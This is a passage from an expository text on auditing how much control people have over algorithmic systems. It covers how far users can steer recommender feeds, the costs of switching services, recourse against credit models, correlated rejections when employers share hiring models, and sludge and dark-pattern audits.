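These audits cover a single round of ratings. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends the measure to several rounds, in which each recommendation depends on how the user rated the previous ones. It also distinguishes past reachability from future reachability. Suppose a user's feed contains only cat videos. If lower ratings for earlier cat videos would have produced a more varied feed, the narrowness is partly the user's own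 doing. If the user now starts watching dog videos and the feed stays the same, they lack control over future recommendations.

The paper's second measure, stability, tracks how far other people could change a user's recommendations by changing their own ratings. Users could lose control this way too, since a seller or a political campaign might run accounts to influence what they are shown. On the smaller MovieLens set, five rounds gave users more reach than one but also gave other people more influence. Matrix factorisation gave users more reach than a recurrent neural network, which uses the order of past ratings, but it was less stable. Making a system more responsive to its users may therefore make it easier for other people to manipulate.

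The paper's summaries contradict one another on the effect of randomness, but in its measurements, lifts were larger when the system was less random. Most lifts were slightly above 1 with β = 0.8, while many were around 1,000 with β = 5, which makes the system much less random. Recommendations were also more stable on average with β = 5. The large lifts are partly due to small starting probabilities. For example, raising the chance that a film is recommended to Leila from one in a million to one in a thousand is a lift of 1,000, but she would hardly notice the change.

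A low score also does not show what is keeping an item out. *FunnelAudit* (2026) addresses this for systems in which several routes feed candidates into the final list. In its example, a user's top ten does not include *Mary Poppins*. Switching off one route leaves the film excluded, but switching off the same route together with another change brings it in. An auditor who tested one component at a time would have wrongly concluded that the route played no part. Only the operator can make these changes, so the method helps assign responsibility for an exclusion but does not measure what the user could have done about it.

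### Steering a live platform

Outsiders usually can't see a commercial platform's scoring model, but they can estimate reachability by trying actions and watching how the recommendations change. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues did this in simulation by slightly raising and lowering ratings and comparing the results. They found ways to raise a film's probability of being recommended, but these worked less well than the ones found by a search with full access to the model. Tests like this can prove that something is reachable, but when a test fails, some other sequence of actions might still have worked.

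The closest thing to a reachability audit of a live platform is *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025), a program that operates TikTok automatically. The researchers designed it to learn by trial and error which actions pull the "For You" feed towards a chosen topic. This would have taken thousands of videos per topic, and TikTok sometimes blocked the program as a suspected bot, so they used a simple rule instead. The program liked a video if a language model classified it as on topic and skipped it otherwise. A comparison run skipped every video.

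After about 100 videos, the account steering towards pets had received three times as many pet videos as the comparison account, and the one steering towards sports twice as many sports videos. Steering towards sad videos in general made no clear difference. But an account that liked sad videos about mental health received twice as many of them as the comparison account after 125 videos and three times as many by the end. Some of these videos were about self-harm. Le and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the exact ratios are not reliable.

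A reachability score, like a plain count of options, doesn't measure whether an item is worth reaching. A platform that made self-harm videos unreachable would lower its users' discovery scores, though few people would call that disempowering.

### Does "not interested" work?

People often want to get rid of a topic rather than find one. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested whether TikTok lets them. The researchers ran automated accounts in the mobile app and cloned them by recording the data one account sent to TikTok and sending the same data from new accounts. This gave them several accounts with the same viewing history, which they could treat differently.

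In a first test, accounts with a history of watching cooking videos each went through another 200 videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 percent for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75 percent for accounts that marked them "Not interested". The last share was statistically indistinguishable from that in a feed with no personalisation. Since 4.75 percent of 200 videos is about ten, each account in that group used the button only about ten times.

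The main experiment had five runs for each of three topics. The researchers first trained accounts to show interest in the topic. They then had some accounts skip videos about it and others mark them "Not interested", again over 200 videos. Finally, they had half of these accounts start watching the topic again. They counted a relapse if an account then received significantly more videos about it than a matching account that was still rejecting them.

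| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of feed on topic after showing interest | 44.5% | 38% | 44.5% |
| Share for an account that skipped everything | 8.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Runs in which "Not interested" worked better than skipping | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Runs with a relapse after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Skipping and pressing "Not interested" both reduced the topic's presence in the feed in every run, and relapses were less common after "Not interested". So TikTok users have an effective way to change their feed, though many may not know it. The button appears only in the share menu or after a long press on the video, and hiding a control like this is a form of choice architecture.

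How to interpret the relapses depends on what the user wants. If someone who had lost interest in cooking videos starts watching them again, a feed that shows more of them is doing what the user wants. Someone trying to stop gambling wants betting videos to stay away even if they click on one in a weak moment, and TikTok's "Not interested" button does not reliably provide this. An auditor who checks only whether a user can change the next few recommendations would miss this difference, so the outcomes tested should include lasting ones.

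Such results can also go out of date quickly, because a company can change its recommender at any time. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after the main study it checked. The researchers had trouble reproducing the methods, and the platform's behaviour had changed. An audit from last year is therefore weak evidence of what users can reach today.

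### The gap between reachable and reached

The main limitation of maximum reachability is that it is an upper bound few users will come near. Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes "perfectly strategic" users who know how the model works. To be recommended a certain thriller, Leila might have to give one star to two comedies she loves and five stars to a documentary she has never seen. She has no way of discovering this, and she might not want the other recommendations that would follow.

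An auditor can use low reachability scores to identify faults in a recommender system, but should not take high scores as proof that its users are in control. If an audit finds that Leila cannot reach a film, no skill or effort with the permitted actions will get it recommended to her, but she may still never see a film that the audit finds she can reach.

One way to narrow the gap is to account for effort. Dean and colleagues measure the difficulty of reaching an item by how far users would have to depart from their existing ratings or, for new items, from the ratings the model predicts. Reaching an item was easier when users rated a random set of films than when they rated the films with the highest predicted ratings. A service could therefore give people more control by including a few unexpected films among those it asks them to rate. The measure still assumes that users know which ratings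 to change, and it uses the same model's predictions to determine what would be out of character for them.

The gap may also exist because ordinary use gives a system too little evidence to change course. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on a large short-video platform to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform temporarily boosted certain short videos for a randomly chosen group of users. In these videos, celebrities told viewers to sleep. The group's late-night use rose by 14.75 percent during the campaign week and its overall use by 2.18 percent, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

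Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the recommender learned. It had been showing some users few celebrity videos, so those users had little chance to show that they liked them. The campaign revealed their interest, and the recommender kept suggesting related videos. The experiment randomised the campaign but not the learning, so this explanation is less certain than the rise in use. If it is right, a feed that would respond to different behaviour can still stay narrow, because the user never sees anything that would prompt that behaviour.

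Better controls might help people reach more of the recommendations that are already possible. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 19 people a mock-up of a feed with sliders for how much weight to give their searches, their clicks, their friends' activity and other data. Users could also choose whether recent behaviour should count for more than old behaviour, and see a log of how their actions had changed their recommendations. In interviews, participants welcomed this kind of influence, but the mock-up had no working recommender behind it, so the study could not test whether the sliders would give it to them.

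A researcher could test such a feature by asking volunteers to bring a particular topic into their feed, or keep one out, with and without the new controls. The share who succeeded within, say, 100 videos would be a more realistic estimate of what users can reach than the maximum. The test would also show whether the controls mainly help people who already understand how recommenders work.

### Engagement, stated preferences and control

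Recommenders learn largely from engagement, such as what people click on and how long they watch. This treats behaviour as a measure of satisfaction, assuming that people watch what they want to see. The sleep campaign shows a weakness in that assumption, because someone who stays up later after a reminder to go to bed has engaged more with the platform but may well regret it in the morning. Wu and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people said they wanted recommendations that were more varied or of more lasting value, while the systems kept basing recommendations on their past clicks.

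In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2023) asked 606 YouTube users in the United States what they would change about their own use, and 71 percent named at least one thing. About 37 percent of their goals were to spend less time on YouTube, and 51 percent were to watch more of some kinds of video or less of others. Educational videos were the most common request. A rise in viewing time would therefore be poor evidence that these users were getting what they wanted, though some may have described who they would like to be more than what they would enjoy.

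The researchers then built SwitchTube, an Android app for watching YouTube videos, to test whether people felt better served when they had more control. It had three versions. The Explore version opened on a page of recommendations, played further videos automatically and added the word "viral" to every search. The Focus version opened on a search box, with recommendations off unless the user turned them on. The Switch version let people switch between the two at any time. Forty-six people who wanted to change their YouTube habits used each version for a week and rated the experience from 1 to 7 after using the app. The table gives the median ratings.

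| | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Support for personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Minutes of use in the week | 117 | 145 | 107 |

Focus and Switch both beat Explore on all three ratings. Switch beat Focus significantly only on satisfaction, and this may partly be because everyone used Switch last. A ranking by viewing time would instead put Focus first and Switch last.

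The app's design makes it possible to compare users' control across versions without relying on how in control they felt. People could do anything in Switch that they could do in Explore or Focus, so by Oberman's comparison of sets, Switch gave them at least as much power as either. Satisfaction was highest in Switch, the version with the most options, and people used the choice, switching a median of 8.5 times in the week. One participant also valued the choice for its own sake: "Even if you don't use it, having the option is always good."

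So satisfaction does sometimes track people's options. One likely reason is that these participants had spent a week with each of the other versions and knew what they were missing. Tomas, who never had an export button on his cheaper plan, had no such comparison when he gave his rating. The participants had also joined the study because they wanted more control over their viewing, so they were more likely than most people to appreciate it.

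SwitchTube also recommended the same popular videos to everyone, which made its recommendations easier to resist and probably less enjoyable. Lukoff and colleagues expect that with personalised recommendations, people might have been more satisfied with Explore but found it less helpful for their goals. If so, satisfaction and goal ratings would have moved in opposite directions on the kind of feed most people use.

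## Whether a person can leave, appeal or go elsewhere

Someone who cannot control what a feed shows them can still close the app. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation serves people badly, they can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice).

A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could go elsewhere. But the option to leave can also weaken complaints, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, whose service stayed poor even though lorries competed with it. The customers most likely to complain had already switched to lorries, and the state covered the railway's losses.

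The number of people who leave a service is poor evidence of whether they can, because few people leave a service that they either love or cannot do without. A structural measure of exit instead records what would happen to a person who tried to leave.

### What leaving would cost

An alternative has to exist for the person in question. A rival accounting service that accepts only large companies adds nothing to Tomas's options. If he does have an alternative, an auditor can estimate what it would cost him to switch in time, money, data and contacts, and how good the new service would be once he got there. Expressed in money, his outside option is

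value of leaving = value of the best alternative − cost of switching

Suppose that over the next two years, Tomas's assistant is worth $900 to him after fees, and a rival would be worth $1,000. His assistant has no export feature, so he would need 30 hours to retype his records. If he values his time at $20 an hour and the rival charges $100 for setup, switching costs him $700, which reduces the rival's value to $300. His provider could raise its fees by $600 over the two years before he would gain by leaving. Ines is in the same position, except that she can move her files in an hour. Switching costs her $120, which leaves the rival worth $880, so her provider could raise its fees by only $20 before she would gain by leaving.

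The gap between $600 and $20 shows how much worse the company could treat Tomas than Ines without losing him, and it does not depend on how either of them rates the service. An auditor should report the separate costs as well as the total, because a person with no savings may be unable to pay the $100 however worthwhile the switch, and losing touch with friends is hard to price. The separate costs should include any the company adds by obstructing cancellation. The best alternative may also be to do without AI, which is possible only for people who still have the skill.

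One drawback of switching AI assistants is that the new one knows nothing about the user. Companies have begun to address this. In March 2026, Google announced in *Make the switch* that users could bring "memories" and chat histories from other assistants into Gemini. To transfer memories, the user pastes a prompt from Gemini into the old assistant, which summarizes what it has stored about them. The user then pastes that summary into Gemini. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* describes the same method for moving to Claude. Despite the article's title, this method can lose information, because the new assistant receives only what the old one includes in its summary.

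Gemini can also import complete chat histories. According to Google's help page *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users can upload up to five files a day of up to 5 gigabytes each, though the old provider may take a day to prepare the files. The page lists the feature as unavailable to under-18s, on work, school and supervised accounts, and in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

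European data protection law gives people a right to receive the data they have provided to a service in a machine-readable form, but it does not require a rival service to accept the file. Someone in Paris may therefore be legally entitled to take their chats out of one assistant but have no easy way to put them into another. A researcher could study how much carries over by having volunteers switch assistants, timing them, and then asking the old and new assistants the same questions about each volunteer's past work.

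### Paying people to leave

Researchers can also estimate the cost of leaving by asking people how much they would have to be paid to do it. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They knew less about the news, but their political views were less polarised and they reported higher well-being. They used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

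Economists would normally treat the payment a person demands to leave Facebook as a measure of what it is worth to them. But people who had wanted money to leave felt better after leaving, and the price they put on Facebook then fell by 14 percent, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual methods may overstate how much people benefit from Facebook.

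A likely explanation is that people had misjudged what life without Facebook would be like, or that four weeks away had weakened a habit. In either case, the price they first named partly reflected how hard it was to imagine leaving. But the price fell by only 14 percent. Facebook also gave people things that a well-being survey may miss, such as news, so the experiment does not show that users were wrong to want compensation.

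### Free to leave alone, stuck together

The Facebook experiment measured what happens when a few people leave and everyone else stays. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues also asked more than 1,000 US college students what they would want if everyone around them left TikTok or Instagram too. They describe the results further in *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

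The researchers asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks. They would later pick an amount at random and offer it to students whose answers implied they would accept it, so a student who exaggerated could miss out on a payment they would have been glad to take. The students answered for three situations. The table gives the average answers among each platform's users.

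| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, while the other participants on campus are also asked to | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| The student and all the other participants on campus | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

About 90 percent of users wanted money to quit a platform while others stayed. But 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users preferred shutting the platform down for everyone to keeping it. Students who did not use the platforms favored a shutdown even more strongly. Including them raised the average amount people would pay for a shutdown to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram.

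Compared with everyone on campus using TikTok, the average user loses $55 by being the only one to leave and gains $24 if everyone leaves. These figures imply that leaving alone is $79 worse than leaving together. For Instagram, the difference is $53. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wished a platform did not exist why they stayed, the most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 76 percent for Instagram and 40 percent for TikTok.

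This is a problem for consumer surplus, the standard economic measure of customers' gain from a product, which is what the product is worth to them minus what they pay. TikTok charges nothing, so its consumer surplus would be $55 per user for the four weeks. That calculation assumes everyone else keeps using TikTok, so it counts not being left out as a benefit, even though TikTok's popularity is the reason people feel left out. By the students' own answers, having TikTok on campus made the average user $24 worse off.

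A company could raise its measured consumer surplus by making things worse for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues note that TikTok doesn't show video comments to people without accounts, and that X doesn't show them full threads. If such a restriction meant that users would require $65 to leave instead of $55, measured consumer surplus would rise by $10 per user, but no user would be better off.

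Students may not be typical, and a four-week break is different from a permanent end. Only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, though 60 percent would have paid for a temporary shutdown. More Instagram users preferred a world without it (57 percent) than would have paid for a shutdown (46 percent). These answers are too inconsistent to establish exactly how many people feel trapped. But only 5 percent of respondents wished for a world without Maps, which the researchers included as a comparison, so the students were not just expressing a general dislike of apps.

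Any of these students could delete TikTok, so a measure of individual exit would count them as free to leave. But they could only have a campus without TikTok if they left as a group. An exit audit should therefore cover whether people can leave together as well as alone. A shutdown would still have hurt the many users in the experiment who valued the platform.

If every other translator uses AI to deliver overnight, Ines may have to use it too or lose her clients, even if all the translators would prefer the old deadlines. Researchers could ask translators how much they would need to be paid to stop using AI while the others continued, and how much they would pay for everyone to stop. Clients' views would matter too, because overnight delivery may make clients much better off.

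Requiring platforms to work with one another could make it easier for people to leave on their own, because they could still reach their contacts. The ACCESS Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require this of online communication services. It was still in committee when Bursztyn and colleagues wrote their 2026 brief, and earlier versions had failed in Congress.

### Can a refused applicant change the outcome?

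If a bank's model refuses Tomas a loan, he might want to know whether he could do anything to change that decision before he tries another bank. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) define recourse as the ability to change a model's decision by altering things within one's control.

A recourse check resembles the reachability audit of a recommender system. The auditor lists the features the model uses and specifies how a person could change each one. Income can rise or fall, for example, while a doctorate can be gained but not lost. A computer then searches for the easiest change that reverses the refusal:

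minimise cost(a) subject to f(x + a) = approve, with a in A(x)

Here x is the list of the person's features, a is a change to them, A(x) is the set of changes open to that person, and f is the model. For linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, a computer can either find the easiest change or prove that none exists.

Ustun and colleagues measure difficulty by comparing the applicant with other people. A difficulty of 0.25 means that the applicant would have to move by at least 25 percentiles on at least one feature to be approved. The check can also list changes that would each get the person approved, such as cutting their debt from $3,250 to $1,000. US law already requires lenders to tell people the main reasons for refusing them credit, but those reasons may not be things they can change.

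In one test, researchers trained several models to predict credit card defaults among 30,000 people. Varying a setting that pushes a model to use fewer features had little effect on accuracy, but it nearly doubled the median difficulty of recourse, from 0.20 to 0.39, and left some people with no recourse. The cause was a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. A developer could avoid making the refusal permanent by recording only whether the person had defaulted recently.

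Another test used financial records for 150,000 people. The researchers trained one model on a sample of all ages and another on a sample that left out everyone under 35, and set both to approve the same share of people. Young adults refused by the first model would need to move some feature by a median of 14% of the whole range of applicants to get approved. For those refused by the second, approval was still possible in principle, but the median change needed was 66%.

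A change that reverses a refusal may also make no sense. The changes listed for one 28-year-old included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. Recourse shows that people's actions can change a decision, but not that the decision is based on good reasons.

*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to check whether a person can change a model's decision to reject them. It works for any type of model whose features take a limited number of values. The check lists every combination of features the person could reach and runs the model on each one. If the model rejects them all, no change the person can make will get them approved.

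The paper's simplest example has two features: whether someone has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Either can become true, but neither can then become false. Of the 42 people for whom both are true, 27 would fail to repay a loan and 15 would repay it. The most accurate model refuses all 42 and approves everyone else. None of the 42 can ever do anything to get approved, including the 15 who would have repaid. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to object to this model.

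Kothari and colleagues then tested three common types of model on real credit data. The table shows the share of refused people who could do nothing to get approved.

| Data | People | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit data | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit data | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

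The best type of model varied by dataset. On the FICO data, a lender could leave fewer people without recourse by choosing XGBoost over the random forest, since the two predicted about equally well. On the largest dataset, the random forest was far better for applicants.

The results depend heavily on how carefully the auditor describes what people can do. On the FICO data, a check that applied only simple rules, such as requiring whole numbers, found an action for about 99 percent of people refused by logistic regression. Many of these actions were impossible because they ignored links between features. For example, a person's account history can't grow by two years unless the person also gets two years older. A widely used tool for suggesting changes gave impossible advice to 42.1 percent of people refused by XGBoost.

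Even the careful figures probably understate how many people have no recourse, because Kothari and colleagues ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone. A carer who cannot work longer hours still counts as having recourse if longer hours would get them the loan. The lender might also replace the model before the applicant has finished making the changes.

Researchers have extended these checks beyond credit. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) examined models that predict whether defendants will reoffend. For 17.3 percent of the defendants predicted to reoffend, the prediction would have stayed the same even if they could have cleared their criminal record. Their predictions depended largely on their age at release and whether they had a record of drug abuse. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) searches for whole groups of possible applicants who have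 no recourse, so a developer can find them before any real person applies.

Some decisions should be hard to reverse. Kothari and colleagues point out that a content filter should resist attempts to get harmful posts through by rewording them. But in lending and hiring, applicants can only look elsewhere if nothing they do could get them accepted.

### Refused by everyone at once

Being able to go elsewhere helps a person little if every other decision-maker gives the same answer. Suppose five employers each reject 20 percent of applicants, and 100,000 people apply to all five. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all five reject the same person is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, so 32 people are rejected everywhere. If all five use the same model with the same cut-off, they reject the same 20,000 people, although each employer's rejection rate is still 20 percent.

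An applicant rejected by one employer has a 99.84 percent chance of being accepted by at least one of the other four if the employers decide independently, but no chance if they all use the same model.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turn this comparison into a score:

homogenisation = share rejected by everyone / (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ)

where r₁ to rₖ are the rejection rates of the k decision-makers. A score of 1 is what independent decisions would produce. In the example, the shared model scores 0.2/0.00032 = 625.

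The score is less informative when most applicants would fail anyway. If the five employers each rejected 90 percent, independent decisions would shut out 59 percent of applicants and a shared model 90 percent. The score would be only 1.5, even though the shared model would shut out another 31 of every 100 applicants. An auditor should therefore report the share of people shut out alongside the score.

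A score above 1 also does not prove that anyone shares a model, since five managers deciding independently may all reject an applicant for a surgeon's job who has no medical degree. Independence is a useful baseline for comparison, but few people would want employers to ignore good evidence because other employers also use it.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues applied a similar comparison to commercial AI services that recognise spoken commands, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. They used 11 datasets, with three competing services for each. The share of cases that all three got wrong ranged from 0.2 to 18.1 percent, and was always higher than it would have been if the services' errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, the services had error rates of 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2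 percent. All three failed in 12.9 percent of cases, compared with the 2.7 percent expected from independent errors.

Toups and colleagues note that a person failed by one service can switch to another, unless every service fails them. Competition did little for people in that position. When one service improved, only about 10 percent of its newly correct answers were on cases that both rivals got wrong, although these made up 27 percent of the cases it could have improved on. Average accuracy can therefore rise while people whom every service fails still have no working alternative.

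### Evidence from real job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same screening company, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each position, a model compared each applicant's play with that of people already doing the job, and either recommended the applicant or did not. A human was unlikely to consider an applicant without a recommendation.

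The models rejected 41.8 percent of applications and recommended the rest. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent were rejected from all of them. If each position had independently rejected 41.8 percent of its applicants, about 3 percent would have been. Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, about 21 (4 percent) were rejected from all ten. One reason for these repeated rejections is that applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so a single bad session could affect every application in that period.

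The employers mostly used different models from the same company. To find out whether applying more widely would help, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on 939 applicants. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people do not apply for every job, so the researchers also simulated applications to positions that similar applicants had tried. An applicant had to apply to 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

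These results are strong evidence that rejections cluster on the same people, but weaker evidence that the shared supplier causes the clustering. The researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, and any competent screening would often reject weak candidates. As a comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. Total rejections closely matched the rate expected if the companies had decided independently. But the fictional applicants were made similarly appealing, which removes one of the main reasons real people's rejections would cluster.

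The same concern applies when employers use language models to read CVs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that each interviewed the quarter of applicants their model ranked highest. If every firm uses the same model and job description, the same three-quarters of applicants get no interview anywhere. If five firms chose independently, about 24 percent would get none. Rejection by every firm was much more common when firms shared one model than when they picked models at random. It was only slightly more common when they used different models from one developer or all used the latest models.

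Sharing only part of a system has less predictable effects. In *Picking on the Same Person*, models trained on the same data usually failed the same people more often. But image models built on a shared foundation model, a large model that developers adapt for many tasks, failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch. Counting how many employers use the same supplier is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether they reject the same people.

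### Do shared models reduce the number of people hired?

The five-employer calculation assumes that each employer accepts everyone who passes. That is realistic for initial screening or for loans, but not for hiring, where jobs are limited. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that if firms hire one after another from a shared ranking, each takes the best candidate still available. A later firm may then hire someone an earlier one rejected, because the candidates ranked higher have already taken jobs. With nine jobs and ten candidates, one person goes without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking, but sharing one changes who that is.

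This is a good reply to the claim that shared algorithms must leave more people jobless, but it does not remove the concern about individual applicants. Someone who misses out this year has a fresh chance next year if firms judge independently, but may come last every time if they keep using the same ranking. A measure of exit should therefore follow people over several rounds of applications, not just count how many find work in one.

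Shared algorithms can also make employers worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analyse two firms that each hire one person. Each can use its own judgement or an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm alone. They prove that, under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, but both would hire better people on average if neither used it. When both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second takes the next name on the same list, including any mistakes in it, instead of ranking the remaining candidates independently.

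It is uncertain how much this matters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related model of hiring and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. But overall welfare can stay high while a few people lose every outside option, so measuring it cannot replace counting the people whom everyone rejects.

### Rights to a human decision

A person with no other recourse and nowhere else to go may still be able to ask for a human to step in. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A company can still make them with the person's explicit consent, for example, but that person can then demand human intervention and contest the result. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

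The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants. Bommasani and colleagues say these requirements apply from 2 August 2026, although in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

The United States has no general right of this kind. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias and to notify applicants, but the city's rules do not require them to offer applicants another way to be assessed. Bommasani and colleagues cite research finding that the law has had limited effect, partly because employers can decide for themselves whether it covers them.

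They also warn that the audits may combine too much data. When they pooled all the positions they studied, each racial group's selection rate passed the test that US regulators use to flag possible discrimination. When they tested each position separately, 10.6 percent failed for Black applicants. A person applies for particular jobs, so an average across the whole market is a poor measure of the options open to them.

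A legal right to human review does little for people if the reviewer simply approves the computer's decision. An auditor can record how many people ask for a review, how long it takes and how often the decision changes, but these figures are ambiguous. If reviewers overturn 2 percent of refusals, the original decisions may have been good, or the reviewers may not be checking them. Krueger's test for careless approval would help tell these apart, for example with a case in which the applicant's income was recorded with a zero missing.

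## Auditing how choices are presented

Tomas's bank could offer human review but hide the request form five menus deep and then make him phone to confirm. A count of options would include human review, but few people in his position would complete the request. Designers influence what people choose through the order and wording of the options, the default, and the effort each option takes. These features make up the choice architecture, and an auditor can record all of them by using the service.

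### How an audit works

The auditor first lists the tasks people might want to do, in pairs of opposites. Examples are joining and cancelling, accepting tracking and refusing it, and handing a decision to an AI agent and taking it back. Using a new account, the auditor then carries out each task from start to finish and records, for every screen:

- the number of clicks and form fields, and the time they take, including any waiting
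- which option the service has preselected, and what happens if the user does nothing
- the wording, such as a refusal button labelled "No, I like paying full price"
- the order, size and colour of the options
- any interruption, such as a discount for staying

A second auditor should repeat the walk independently, because some of these entries involve judgement. The last step is to compare each path with its opposite. Suppose joining Tomas's accounting service takes 2 clicks and cancelling takes 6:

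effort ratio = clicks to cancel / clicks to join = 6/2 = 3

These numbers are realistic. In a 2023 complaint about Amazon's Prime subscription, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that customers could join with one or two clicks, but that cancelling took six clicks across four pages with fifteen options. Amazon staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem.

An auditor who compares opposite actions, such as subscribing and cancelling, doesn't have to decide how many clicks are too many. If subscribing takes two clicks, the company has already shown that it can build a two-click process. European Commission guidance likewise states that cancelling should be as easy as subscribing, but Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act* points out that companies still don't know exactly what they must do to comply. ECC-Net, the network of European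 Consumer Centres, would instead set a fixed limit of two to three clicks. A service that takes six clicks to subscribe and six to cancel would have a perfect ratio of 1 but exceed that limit. A company could also improve its ratio by making it harder to subscribe, so an auditor should report the number of clicks for each action as well as the ratio.

Clicks are a rough measure of effort, because a phone call counts as one step but might take 40 minutes. If joining takes 20 seconds and cancelling takes three minutes, cancelling takes nine times as long but only three times as many clicks. Some extra steps are reasonable, since Tomas would want a warning before the service deleted his records.

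An effort ratio doesn't measure how many people a design influences. For that, researchers have to show different versions to randomly chosen users and compare what they choose. The result is a behavioural measure:

steering effect = share choosing an option when the design favours it − share choosing it under a neutral design

### Sludge audits

Governments use a similar procedure, called a sludge audit, to find obstacles in their own services. OECD OPSI, a public-sector innovation observatory, defines sludge as unjustified friction that hinders people when they use a service or complete a process. The audit maps each step and estimates the time and effort it takes. According to OECD OPSI's *Behavioural science spotting the sludge*, some of the most advanced work comes from the government of New South Wales, Australia, which has coached other countries in its method. Sixteen governments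 from 14 countries carried out audits in the first round, and the OECD's *Fixing frictions* bases its recommendations on ten of the cases.

Suppose 20,000 people a year ask a city to review an automated decision about their housing benefit. Each spends 30 minutes on the form, 40 minutes finding documents and 20 minutes waiting on the phone. The total is 20,000 × 1.5 = 30,000 hours a year. Finding documents takes the longest, so the city could save the most time by asking for fewer of them. The US government makes similar estimates for its own paperwork. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has argued for regular sludge audits, cites an official figure of 9.78 billion hours for 2015.

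Such totals mostly cover people who finish. If the city demanded so many documents that half the applicants gave up, the total might fall even though the procedure would be stopping more people from getting a review. Auditors should therefore also record how many people start but don't finish. AI agents that fill in forms could save hours for the people who have them and none for everyone else, so auditors would have to time both groups.

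Applying the definition also requires judging what is "unjustified". An identity check, for example, takes time but may prevent someone else from claiming Tomas's money.

### How common are dark patterns?

Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) made the first large count of dark patterns in *Dark Patterns at Scale*. They built a program that visited shopping sites, added products to the basket and went as far as the checkout, saving the text it found. The researchers then grouped similar pieces of text and searched them for dark patterns, such as countdown timers and claims that an item was nearly sold out. According to *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022), the program covered 11,286 English-language sites, selected from 361,102 of the most visited sites on the web. The researchers found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of the 11,286 sites, or 11.1 percent.

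This figure was a minimum, because the program collected only text and never tried to cancel anything. Studies that use human reviewers find much higher rates. Di Geronimo and colleagues (2020) examined 240 popular mobile apps and found at least one dark pattern in 95 percent of them, with an average of more than seven per app.

In early 2024, consumer protection authorities from 26 countries checked 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions. They found at least one possible dark pattern on 75.7 percent and more than one on 66.8 percent. Among sellers with automatic renewal, about four in five gave customers no way to turn it off while signing up. The authorities did not decide whether any of these designs were illegal. They also chose which services to check, so the figures are not estimates for all subscriptions.

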